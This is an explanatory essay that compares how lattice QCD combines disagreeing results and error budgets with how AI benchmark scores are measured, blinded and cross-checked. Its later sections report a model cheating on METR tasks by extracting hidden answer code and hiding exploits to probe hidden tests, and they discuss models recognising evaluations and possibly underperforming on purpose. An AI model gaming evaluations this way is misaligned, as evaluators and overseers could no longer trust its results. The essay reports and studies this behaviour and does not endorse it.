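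FLAG also converts both quantities into values of |V_us|, assuming that the row adds up to one, and averages them. For N_f = 2+1+1 the χ² per degree of freedom is about 2.0, so FLAG stretches the error by 1.4 and obtains 0.22483(61). For N_f = 2+1 it obtains 0.22490(54) without stretching the error. The N_f = 2+1 average has the smaller error, even though the best individual calculations include charm, because the more precise N_f = 2+1+1 results disagree slightly with each other.

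### Two B-meson decays

The disagreement is much worse for two decays that physicists use to determine |V_ub|, the smallest entry in the first row of the CKM matrix. In one, a B meson decays into a pion, a lepton and a neutrino, and in the other, a B_s meson, which contains a strange quark, decays into a kaon, a lepton and a neutrino. As in kaon decay, experiments measure the product of the CKM entry and a form factor.

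These form factors depend on q², the square of the energy and momentum that the lepton and neutrino carry away. There are two of them, f₊ and f₀, which must be equal at q² = 0. Decays into electrons and muons depend almost entirely on f₊. Existing lattice calculations of the decay to a pion cover only about the upper third of the range of q², while most of the measured decays lie lower down. To connect the two regions, physicists write each form factor roughly as

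f(q²) = (a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + …) / (1 − q²/M²)

where z is a function of q² that stays small throughout the range. M is the mass of a heavier meson that makes the form factor rise steeply at high q².

Collaborations fit their form factors in different ways, so FLAG can't average the fit coefficients directly. It uses each published fit to calculate values at a few points in q², then fits one curve per form factor to all the points together. For the decay of a B meson to a pion, FLAG combines results from Fermilab/MILC (2015), RBC/UKQCD (2015) and JLQCD (2022), and treats them as uncorrelated. It leaves out a 2006 HPQCD calculation because HPQCD did not publish the correlations between its two form factors.

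The joint fit has a χ² of 43.6 for 12 degrees of freedom. If the errors were right, chance would produce a value at least this high only about twice in 100,000 cases. The collaborations disagree most about the slope of f₀. FLAG multiplied all the errors by 1.9, which raised the error on the leading coefficient of f₊ from under 3% to 5%, giving 0.423 ± 0.021.

| Decay | Calculations in the fit | χ² per degree of freedom | Stretch factor |
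|---|---|---|---|
| B to pion, lepton and neutrino | Fermilab/MILC 2015, RBC/UKQCD 2015, JLQCD 2022 | 3.63 | 1.9 |
| B_s to kaon, lepton and neutrino | HPQCD 2014, Fermilab/MILC 2019, RBC/UKQCD 2023 | 3.82 | 1.95 |
| B to kaon and two charged leptons | HPQCD 2013, Fermilab/MILC 2015 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

The fit for the B_s decay is just as bad, although this decay should be the easier of the first two because simulations can reach the kaon's mass without a long chiral extrapolation. The fit has also got worse since the 2021 edition. RBC/UKQCD replaced its 2015 result with one from a calculation that added a finer lattice spacing and a lighter pion, and its f₀ moved up, further from the others. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the errors of at least some of the calculations are underestimated.

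Tsang lists five sets of form factors for which FLAG had to enlarge the errors, the three in the table and two for D mesons. The problem does not affect every B decay. Three independent calculations of the decay to a D* meson agree well, according to *Untangling the heavy-flavor mess* (Vaquero, DeTar and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Fermilab and MILC collaborations.

### The search for a cause

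In their 2023 paper on the B_s decay, the RBC and UKQCD collaborations suggested that part of the disagreement comes from the form factors that groups choose to extrapolate. Many groups work with two other functions, f∥ and f⊥, which are more convenient on the lattice. They take these to zero spacing and the real pion mass, and only then convert them. For the B_s decay, the conversion for f₀ is

f₀ = √(2M_B) / (M_B² − M_K²) × [(M_B − E) f∥ + (E² − M_K²) f⊥]

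where M_B and M_K are the masses of the B_s meson and the kaon, and E is the kaon's energy.

This conversion is exact at each data point, so a group could instead convert before extrapolating. The two orders give different answers only because the fit functions differ. These functions include a factor like 1/(1 − q²/M²), which comes from a meson with a definite spin. f₊ and f₀ each correspond to a single spin, so it is clear which meson belongs in the factor. f∥ and f⊥ mix the two spins, so a group that extrapolates them has to make an assumption that is not quite true.

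RBC/UKQCD extrapolated both ways and got a higher f₀ when they converted before extrapolating. Tsang, who reviewed the result, reports that the difference grows with the kaon's momentum and remains after all the errors are included. |V_ub| depends mostly on f₊, but the difference in f₀ also affects it because groups force the two form factors to be equal at q² = 0.

If this were the main cause, changing the order should also shift the Fermilab and MILC results. The collaborations tested this on their 2015 and 2019 calculations. Vaquero and colleagues report that the two methods agree to well within one error for both decays, and conclude that the choice of order cannot explain the tensions between collaborations.

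This test is fairly direct, because the 2019 Fermilab/MILC calculation used f∥ and f⊥. The choice may still explain much of the change in RBC/UKQCD's result between 2015 and 2023, but that change widened the gap, and the Fermilab/MILC result does not show a similar change. So far the reanalysis appears only in a short conference report, which plots the comparison for the B_s decay and says that the other decay behaves similarly.

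The two accounts differ on the Fermilab and MILC collaborations' comparison of the two methods for D mesons. Tsang describes the differences as statistically significant and similar to those RBC/UKQCD found, while Vaquero and colleagues call the effect scarcely visible.

So most of the disagreement is unexplained. One possible source is the chiral extrapolation, which contributes the largest error in the calculations of the decay to a pion. The pion can have an energy of about 1 GeV, where chiral perturbation theory may not apply. All three groups used a version of the theory meant for energetic pions, and Aoki and colleagues point out that later work found a flaw in it. This shared flaw would not by itself make the groups' results disagree, but it could affect fits to different pion masses differently.

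The groups also treat the bottom quark differently. Fermilab/MILC and RBC/UKQCD used special heavy-quark actions, while JLQCD simulated quarks up to 2.44 times the charm mass and extrapolated to the bottom mass. The shape of the curve in q² is another possible cause. Harrison (2025), in *Improved Lattice QCD B_c → J/ψ Vector, Axial-Vector, and Tensor Form Factors*, studied a different decay with data over the whole q² range and found that fits to the upper third alone could be unexpectedly wrong near q² = 0 if they left out higher-order terms.

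The Fermilab and MILC collaborations are working on two new calculations that both include the two problem decays and should help to separate these effects. One uses a special heavy-quark action with spacings from 0.15 to 0.06 fm, and its results were still blinded when Vaquero and colleagues described them. The other uses the same action for all the quarks and spacings down to 0.03 fm, so it can simulate the bottom quark directly. The two calculations share three ensembles, so any disagreement on those must come from the treatment of the heavy quark or from the analysis. In *B → D\*ℓν from LQCD*, Vaquero (2026) expected results from the first within months and complete results from the second in a few years.

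### What a stretched error means

The stretch factor would be exactly right if every group had underestimated its error by the same proportion, but nobody expects that. When three calculations disagree, it is at least as likely that one contains a serious mistake and the other two have correctly estimated errors. The formula then makes the two good results look less precise than they are, and the bad one still pulls the average towards itself.

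The stretched error works reasonably well with the invented numbers. Leaving out B would move the average from 1.1997 to 1.1953, and leaving out C would move it to 1.2026. Both shifts are within the stretched error of 0.0049, so if either B or C was wrong, the published range would still include the average of the other results. With the unstretched error of 0.0029, the average without B would be well outside the range and the average without C right at its edge.

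The method does less well with many results. If M results all have the same quoted error σ, the stretched error on their average is

S × σ/√M = √[Σ(xᵢ − x_av)² / (M(M − 1))]

and σ cancels out. The error depends only on the scatter, and it shrinks as more results come in. Suppose that ten invented calculations split evenly, five giving 1.19 and five giving 1.21, all with tiny errors. Their average is 1.200 with a stretched error of 0.0033, a range that contains none of the ten results. If the split comes from two ways of doing the extrapolation, one of which is wrong, the true value is probably near 1.19 or 1.21.

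Tsang objects that inflating the errors this way treats the total errors as purely statistical. Averaging reduces statistical errors, but it cannot reduce a systematic error that several groups share, because that error has the same sign in all their results. Tsang therefore calls the stretch factors only indicative and says physicists need to understand where the tensions come from. He traces the difficulty to the habit of adding systematic errors in quadrature. His proposed benchmarks are meant to help find the cause of the tensions.

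A group could instead take the midpoint between the highest and lowest results and use half the difference between them as the error, as RBC/UKQCD did with its eight continuum fits. For A, B and C this gives 1.1995 ± 0.0065. The error would not shrink as more groups made the same mistake, but a single poor calculation could make it very large.

The stretch factor is also noisy when there are few results. With three independent results and correct errors, χ² per degree of freedom exceeds 1 in 37% of cases and reaches the 2.88 of the invented example in about 6%. FLAG therefore often stretches errors that are already correct. Chance does not explain the poor fit for the B-meson decays, however, because a fit that poor is much less likely when the errors are correct.

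In those decays, the groups disagree mainly about f₀, but FLAG multiplies the errors on all the coefficients, including those of f₊, by the same factor of 1.9. This widens the error on f₊ when the average is used to extract |V_ub|, even though f₀ hardly affects the decay rate. That may be sensible, since the two functions are linked at q² = 0 and an unexplained error in one could well affect the other. But the factor is based on how poorly the whole fit agrees with the data, so it could be too large or too small for f₊ alone.

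## Error budgets and blinding for AI experiments

FLAG can stretch an error only because every group whose results it averages has published an error. In AI research, a result is usually a score, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. An error budget for a score would have at least six lines.

| Source of error | How to measure it | How it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Repeat the test with new random seeds | With the square root of the number of runs |
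| Choice of test items | Resample the items and see how far the score moves | With the square root of the number of independent items |
| Prompts and harness (the software around a model in a test) | Run the same model in several harnesses | No known rule |
| Errors in the answer key or grader | Check a random sample by hand | As people find and correct them |
| Test items seen in training | Compare scores on public and private items of the same kind | No known rule, though fresh items remove it |
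| Incomplete elicitation (failing to draw out all of a model's ability) | Add tools, time or better prompts and see whether the score rises | No known rule |

The errors from seeds and test items are statistical and behave like the error from a finite number of configurations. For the other errors, AI research has nothing like Symanzik's expansion or chiral perturbation theory to predict how fast they fall, and for the harness, it isn't clear what zero error would mean.

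### Seeds and test items

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has itemised the uncertainties in its best-known measurement, the time horizon (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do it. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explained that the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, and warned that many people overstate its precision.

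METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and typically runs each model eight times on each task. It then fits the curve

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people a time t. The 50% horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

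METR estimates the error with a bootstrap that draws families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. Tasks in a family resemble each other, so drawing whole families serves the same purpose as binning configurations.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from random seeds. If a model always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, a thousand attempts at each give the same score as one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice of tasks is the larger source of error, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's interval as 5 to 66 hours.

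In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The square-root rule, applied to the logarithm of the horizon and the number of long tasks, predicts about 2.7 times, so the interval shrank roughly as much as expected.

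But the new suite also changed the central estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The square-root rule assumes that the items are a random sample from one population. In lattice QCD the action defines that population exactly, but nobody has defined the population of all software tasks, so a new suite partly measures a new quantity.

### A budget for one time horizon

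METR's March 2026 analysis gives sizes for the main uncertainties in the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | interval from 5 to 66 hours |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower |
| Noise in the task lengths | about 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

Most of the alternatives that METR tried lower the horizon. Lattice groups would add such errors in quadrature, but that would be misleading here because it leaves the central value unchanged. With private tasks only and a correction for noise, the standard curve gives 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR says that reasonable choices generally stay inside the interval, but this one is only just inside it.

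A model may have seen the public tasks in training. They make up about 15% of the suite, and for most models leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. The large drop for Claude Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few public tasks about optimising AI code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Comparing public and private tasks can't settle whether prior exposure raised these scores, because all five tasks of this kind are public.

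On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fit, which had penalized large values of β and so flattened every curve. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it made progress look somewhat faster than it was. A change of 20% is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but the bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake because every resample was fitted with the same penalty.

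The shape of the curve can also distort the horizon estimate. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve flattens to allow for this, which raises the estimated horizon. Similarly, the straight line in the invented lattice example tilted to make up for a missing term.

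METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR also compared how well the fits predicted results on task families left out of the fitting, and a curve with the same β for every model did best. This is a sensible test, but the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it gives little evidence about the top of the range, where the curves differ most.

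In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

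### Extrapolating to zero noise

METR's treatment of task lengths comes closest to a lattice extrapolation. Some lengths come from timing people and the rest are estimates, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. METR couldn't remove this noise, so it added more. It multiplied the lengths by random factors of increasing spread, refitted the horizon each time and followed the trend back to zero noise:

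h(λ) = h(0) × e^(cλ)

The real data are at λ = 0, data with twice the noise variance are at λ = 1, and noise-free data would be at λ = −1. For Claude Opus 4.6 the result was 7 hours 38 minutes.

METR chose the exponential form, and no theory comparable to Symanzik's supports it. The trend is also hard to see, since doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR warns against relying on these numbers. Timing more people would be a better test, just as adding a finer lattice spacing is in lattice QCD. When METR enlarged the suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

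### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for OpenAI's flagship model in the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score rose to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

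Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, looks a little like a lattice spacing because an evaluator can raise it in steps. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at low effort, and 38.6%, 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% as effort rose to its maximum. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Extrapolating from the Standard scores would be hard, and no smooth curve through them would lead to 99.9%.

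The effect also appears with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show that the effect is real.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the apparent progress between two models. OpenAI's launch text for Astra gave a score of 99.9%, which many reports compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

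Universality requires two lattice actions to agree at zero lattice spacing, but two harnesses need not agree, because no parameter like the lattice spacing connects them. The harness is better treated as part of the definition of the quantity, like the convention for a quark mass, although physicists can convert a mass between conventions and no formula converts a Standard score into a Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize now reports both scores, clearly labelled, because they measure different things.

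Elicitation has a similar limitation, because a better harness may always exist. A valid score therefore shows only that a model can do at least that well. The matrix method for two nucleons also gives one-sided limits, but adding operators can only bring its estimate closer to a definite energy. The best possible harness is not well defined, and nobody can say how far a given test is from it.

### Cheating and faulty answer keys

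A score is a lower limit on ability only if the successes are genuine. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
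|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The results differ by a factor of more than 23, and running more attempts would not make them agree. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting attempts that involve cheating as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so the harness and scoring errors are not independent.

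Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the FrontierMath set of very hard mathematics problems, used to collect errors only as it came across them. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. On that basis, it estimated that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the set, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The earlier "conservative" figure for the error rate had been too low by a factor of four, and some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had wrong answers.

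A small audit would have shown this much earlier. If 42% of problems contain errors that a careful checker would notice, a random sample of 50 gives an estimate of 42 ± 7%, far from 10%. A faulty answer key, like a bug in a lattice calculation, doesn't show up in the scatter of the results, so people have to look for it.

The grader is another source of error when a task has no single right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks included scoring philosophical arguments, which the models did worse than people. An evaluator who uses a model to grade open-ended work should therefore have people grade a sample too.

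### How far scaling laws go

Scaling laws are AI's nearest counterpart to the lattice extrapolation formulas. They describe how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and β is unrelated to the slope of METR's curve. E is the loss of an infinitely large model with unlimited data, so this formula does have a limit to extrapolate to, like Q(0).

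The exponents come from the fit, though, whereas Symanzik's theory fixes the leading power of the lattice spacing in advance. They are also small, so with the fitted α of 0.34, halving the model-size term takes almost eight times as many parameters, while halving an a² error takes a spacing only 1.4 times finer. The fit can also be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published formula didn't fit data they reconstructed from the original plots. They calculated that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training experiments, when the original team had probably run fewer than 500.

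A scaling law can supply an error bar for the predicted loss of a larger training run, but no established formula converts that loss into the chance of completing an eight-hour task in a particular harness. Even a perfect scaling law would not cover errors from the harness, the answer key or the elicitation.

### Hiding the answer

Lattice groups hide the result from the analysts, while AI evaluators more often hide the test from the model and its developer. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems. Keeping the rest private makes them harder to train on but doesn't hide them all from every developer, because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

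A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a group tests ten equally good versions of a system on 300 items each. A score of 60% then has a statistical error of 2.8 points. If the ten errors are independent, the best-scoring version will look about 4 points better than it is, on average. A group that publishes only that score has selected for noise, so it needs a second held-out set for the final result.

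An analysis plan fixed in advance prevents some of this. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so 11.3 hours was the default and the other two values were alternatives. An evaluator without a rule could have picked whichever value suited it. METR's March correction, however, came after everyone had seen the horizons. As with the late renormalisation fix in a muon calculation, readers have to rely on the group to report what changed and by how much, which METR did.

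A time horizon could easily be blinded the way lattice results are. One person would multiply every task length by the same hidden number b. The fitted curve depends only on t/h, the ratio of task length to horizon, so the fit would return b × h, with the same β and the same quality of fit. The analysts could choose a curve and decide which tasks to drop without knowing whether the horizon was 5 hours or 12. They would still see which choices raise the horizon, and anyone who remembered the length of one task could work out b.

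Hiding labels would help most with decisions about individual runs. A reviewer who judges whether an attempt was cheating should not know which model made it or how the decision affects the horizon. An experienced reviewer may still recognise a model from its style.

Automated researchers make these precautions more important because they can try thousands of analyses. If 1,000 independent analyses look for an effect that does not exist, about 50 will find one at the usual 5% level, and the highest result will be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. Requiring about 4.1 standard errors would keep the chance of any false finding at 5%, but setting that threshold requires knowing how many analyses were run.

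Trying many analyses is fine if the group reports them all, much as Bazavov and colleagues did with their 640 fits. A complete log of an automated researcher's work would make its attempts easier to count than a person's. Its operators could also give the final analysis to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier results, which lattice physicists can't forget once they have seen them. That copy may still know published values from its training.

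Blinding in lattice QCD protects people acting in good faith, and an automated researcher may not fit that description. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Held-out answers and blinding factors therefore have to be stored on a system that the automated researcher can't reach. For now, people should probably also write the analysis plan. According to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

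### When the model recognises the test

A language model may detect that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Lattice QCD doesn't have this problem, because measuring a gluon configuration doesn't change it.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can tell evaluations from real use. Models classified 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. These were 2025 models answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

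In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that the model showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models behaved much better, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner result would then be consistent with either better behaviour or better concealment, an ambiguity that has no counterpart in a lattice error budget.

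Evaluators can compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't. However, the two sets may differ in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. More realistic tests should reduce recognition, but no theory predicts how quickly it falls as realism increases.

### A checklist for an AI result

FLAG excludes a calculation from its averages if it has even one red square. A similar rule makes sense for the first three questions below, because a good score means little if the reference answers are wrong, the system could access them, or nobody knows what counted as success.

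1. Has someone checked a random sample of the answer key and the grader's decisions by hand, and reported the error rate?
2. Could the system under test, or the system doing the analysis, have reached the held-out answers?
3. Did the evaluators fix the rule for cheating before they saw the scores, and do they also give the result under other rules?
4. Does the error bar cover the choice of items as well as repeated runs, and does it keep related items together?
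5. Do all the models in a comparison use the same harness, and is there a score from at least one other?
6. Was the score still rising when the evaluators last added time, tools or reasoning effort? If so, it is only a lower limit.
7. Do scores on public and private items of the same kind agree?
8. Do most of the systematic errors push the result the same way? If so, the central value should move, or the error bar should be longer on that side.
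9. How many analyses did the group or its AI system try, and where is the log?
10. Which choices changed after anyone saw the result, and by how much did each one move it?
11. Has anyone tested whether the model recognises the test, and whether its behaviour changes when it does?

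## Replication and outside review when AI systems do the research

A checklist is more useful if someone other than the researchers applies it. In lattice QCD, other collaborations and FLAG do much of this checking, and nearly everyone involved is a physicist. But AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) now do parts of lattice calculations, and they do some AI research with little human help. If AI systems also check this work, the checks may be less independent than they look.

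### AI agents in lattice QCD

Two groups have built agents that automate different parts of a lattice calculation. *LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes the programs that compute correlation functions. *LaMET-Agent* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that analyses existing correlation functions.

A physicist tells LQCDMaster in ordinary language what to measure. One part of the system writes a plan and another criticises it, and the physicist can change the plan before the agent writes any code. The most error-prone step is the Wick contraction, which lists every way of pairing the quarks that one operator creates with the quarks that another removes, each with the correct sign. A proton has 2 terms, a deuteron 36 and a triton (one proton and two neutrons) 2,880. A program with one wrong sign still runs and returns a plausible correlation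 function, so the language model gets the terms from a fixed, deterministic program instead of writing them itself.

Gao and colleagues tested the agent on 70 tasks and compared its output with that of expert-written programs for the same quantities. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model, 63 results matched to about one part in 10¹², and three more differed only in an overall sign. The other four were wrong, and all involved three-point functions, in which a proton or similar particle interacts with a current on its way through the lattice. These four programs had passed the automatic checks and run without errors, and only the comparison with expert code showed that they were wrong. The agent took between 3.5 and 11 minutes per task, compared with one to eight hours for an expert. Claude Code, a general coding agent that had the software's documentation but not the specialised tools,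 produced no working program for any of the 20 simplest tasks.

The group then calculated a quantity that, to their knowledge, nobody had computed before. The result agreed within statistical errors with that of a program they had written separately. This is a weak test because both programs used the same ensemble. If the programs made the same measurement, their results should have agreed almost exactly, as in the 63 matching tasks.

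The benchmark also tests only the code. Most of the field now blames the choice of operators for the dispute over whether two nucleons bind, and a perfect match with expert code would not have revealed that mistake. LQCDMaster does not yet do the fitting, the step where false plateaus misled researchers.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 56 matches and changed which tasks failed. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the 13 meson three-point functions, while DeepSeek missed six. The counts in each category imply that the models missed at most four of the same tasks. Comparing their outputs would therefore have exposed at least three of GPT-5.4's seven misses and ten of DeepSeek's fourteen. But both models used the same contraction program and the same expert instructions, so the comparison cannot reveal a mistake in the program or the instructions.

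LaMET-Agent runs analyses that use large-momentum effective theory, a method for calculating how the momentum of a fast-moving hadron is divided among its quarks. The steps are fits to the correlation functions, renormalisation, a Fourier transform, a conversion to the standard definition of the quantity and, where the data allow it, an extrapolation. Fixed routines do all the arithmetic. The language model helps the user set up the analysis and recommends parameters, such as fit ranges, that the user has left open. The software rejects recommendations outside set limits and records the rest. The model also writes a final review, which cannot change the results.

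He and colleagues validated the system by repeating four published analyses of pions and kaons, and report results consistent with the originals. They used the original correlation functions, so the comparison could not have exposed an error in those data.

The kaon analysis also shows that agreement with a known answer can be weak evidence that an analysis is sound. The system requires each fit to have a p-value of at least 0.05. Eight of the nine kaon fits failed this test, with a median chi-squared per degree of freedom of 3.5, and the system continued with a warning. At two of the three points where He and colleagues quote the quality of the final extrapolation, chi-squared per degree of freedom was above 5. The result still agreed with the published one within its errors, but fits this poor make those errors unreliable.

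In the pion analyses, the fits to the long-distance data had the opposite problem, with a chi-squared per degree of freedom of 0.003 in one case and 0.05 in the other. Values this low can mean that the errors are too large or that the fit ignored correlations between neighbouring points. The automated review attributed them to consistency between the model and the data, though it did not call this validation.

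He and colleagues say they still need to repeat their runs, compare the results with those of human experts, and compare language models from different companies. Repeating an analysis with the same settings reproduces the result, but a new request to the language model may return a different fit range. The error budget could include the spread in results between such requests, just as it includes the spread between fits.

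They also do not describe any blinding. The people who set up the four analyses knew the published answers. A constant blinding factor would cancel, because the renormalisation divides one correlation function by another and fixes the overall normalisation. The blinding factor would have to change with the distance between the quark fields. More analyses of this kind will probably follow, and He and colleagues already cite an autonomous one, *Automated Extraction of Collins-Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD* (2026).

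### How much a copy adds

An AI system can repeat an analysis a hundred times for little money. Suppose that N results each have an error s, and that the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The variance of their average is

(1/N²) × [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] = s² [r + (1 − r)/N]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. The average is as precise as the average of

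N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

independent results. If r is 0.5, a hundred copies are worth 1.98 independent results, and no number of copies is worth more than two. The error on the average is 0.71s. A group that treated the hundred results as independent would quote 0.10s, which is seven times too small. FLAG's 100% correlation rule would count all the copies as one result and give an error of s. That is a little too cautious for r = 0.5, but much closer than ignoring the correlation.

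*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) have estimated this effect for panels of language models that judge or label other material. The formula gives the last column of the table and the correlation in the last row.

| Panel | Judges | Average r | Worth in independent judges | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
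| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, a hundred judges would be equivalent to 1.9 independent judges if they came from one family, and to 2.9 if they had the cross-family correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

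*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for automated research, because people will want to use the best models for both the research and the checking.

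Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten groups of benchmarks, shared failures were still more common than chance would predict.

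They also found a way to choose less similar models. They measured how much better a program compresses two models' texts together than separately, since the gain is larger when the texts share more patterns. On a scale where 0 means chance, shared failure was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. When they compared the meaning of the texts instead, shared failure was 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs. The compression measure could help in choosing a second model to check the first, although even the pairs it rated least similar shared more failures than chance.

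A majority vote among models does not always beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, so whether voting helps depends on the task and on how much the models differ in quality. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but it covered only 46 questions and the effect was not statistically significant.

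All these correlations come from questions with fixed answers. Whole research projects could be more correlated, because copies of a model would make many of the same choices, or less correlated, because small early differences can send projects in different directions.

### Research that AI agents have done

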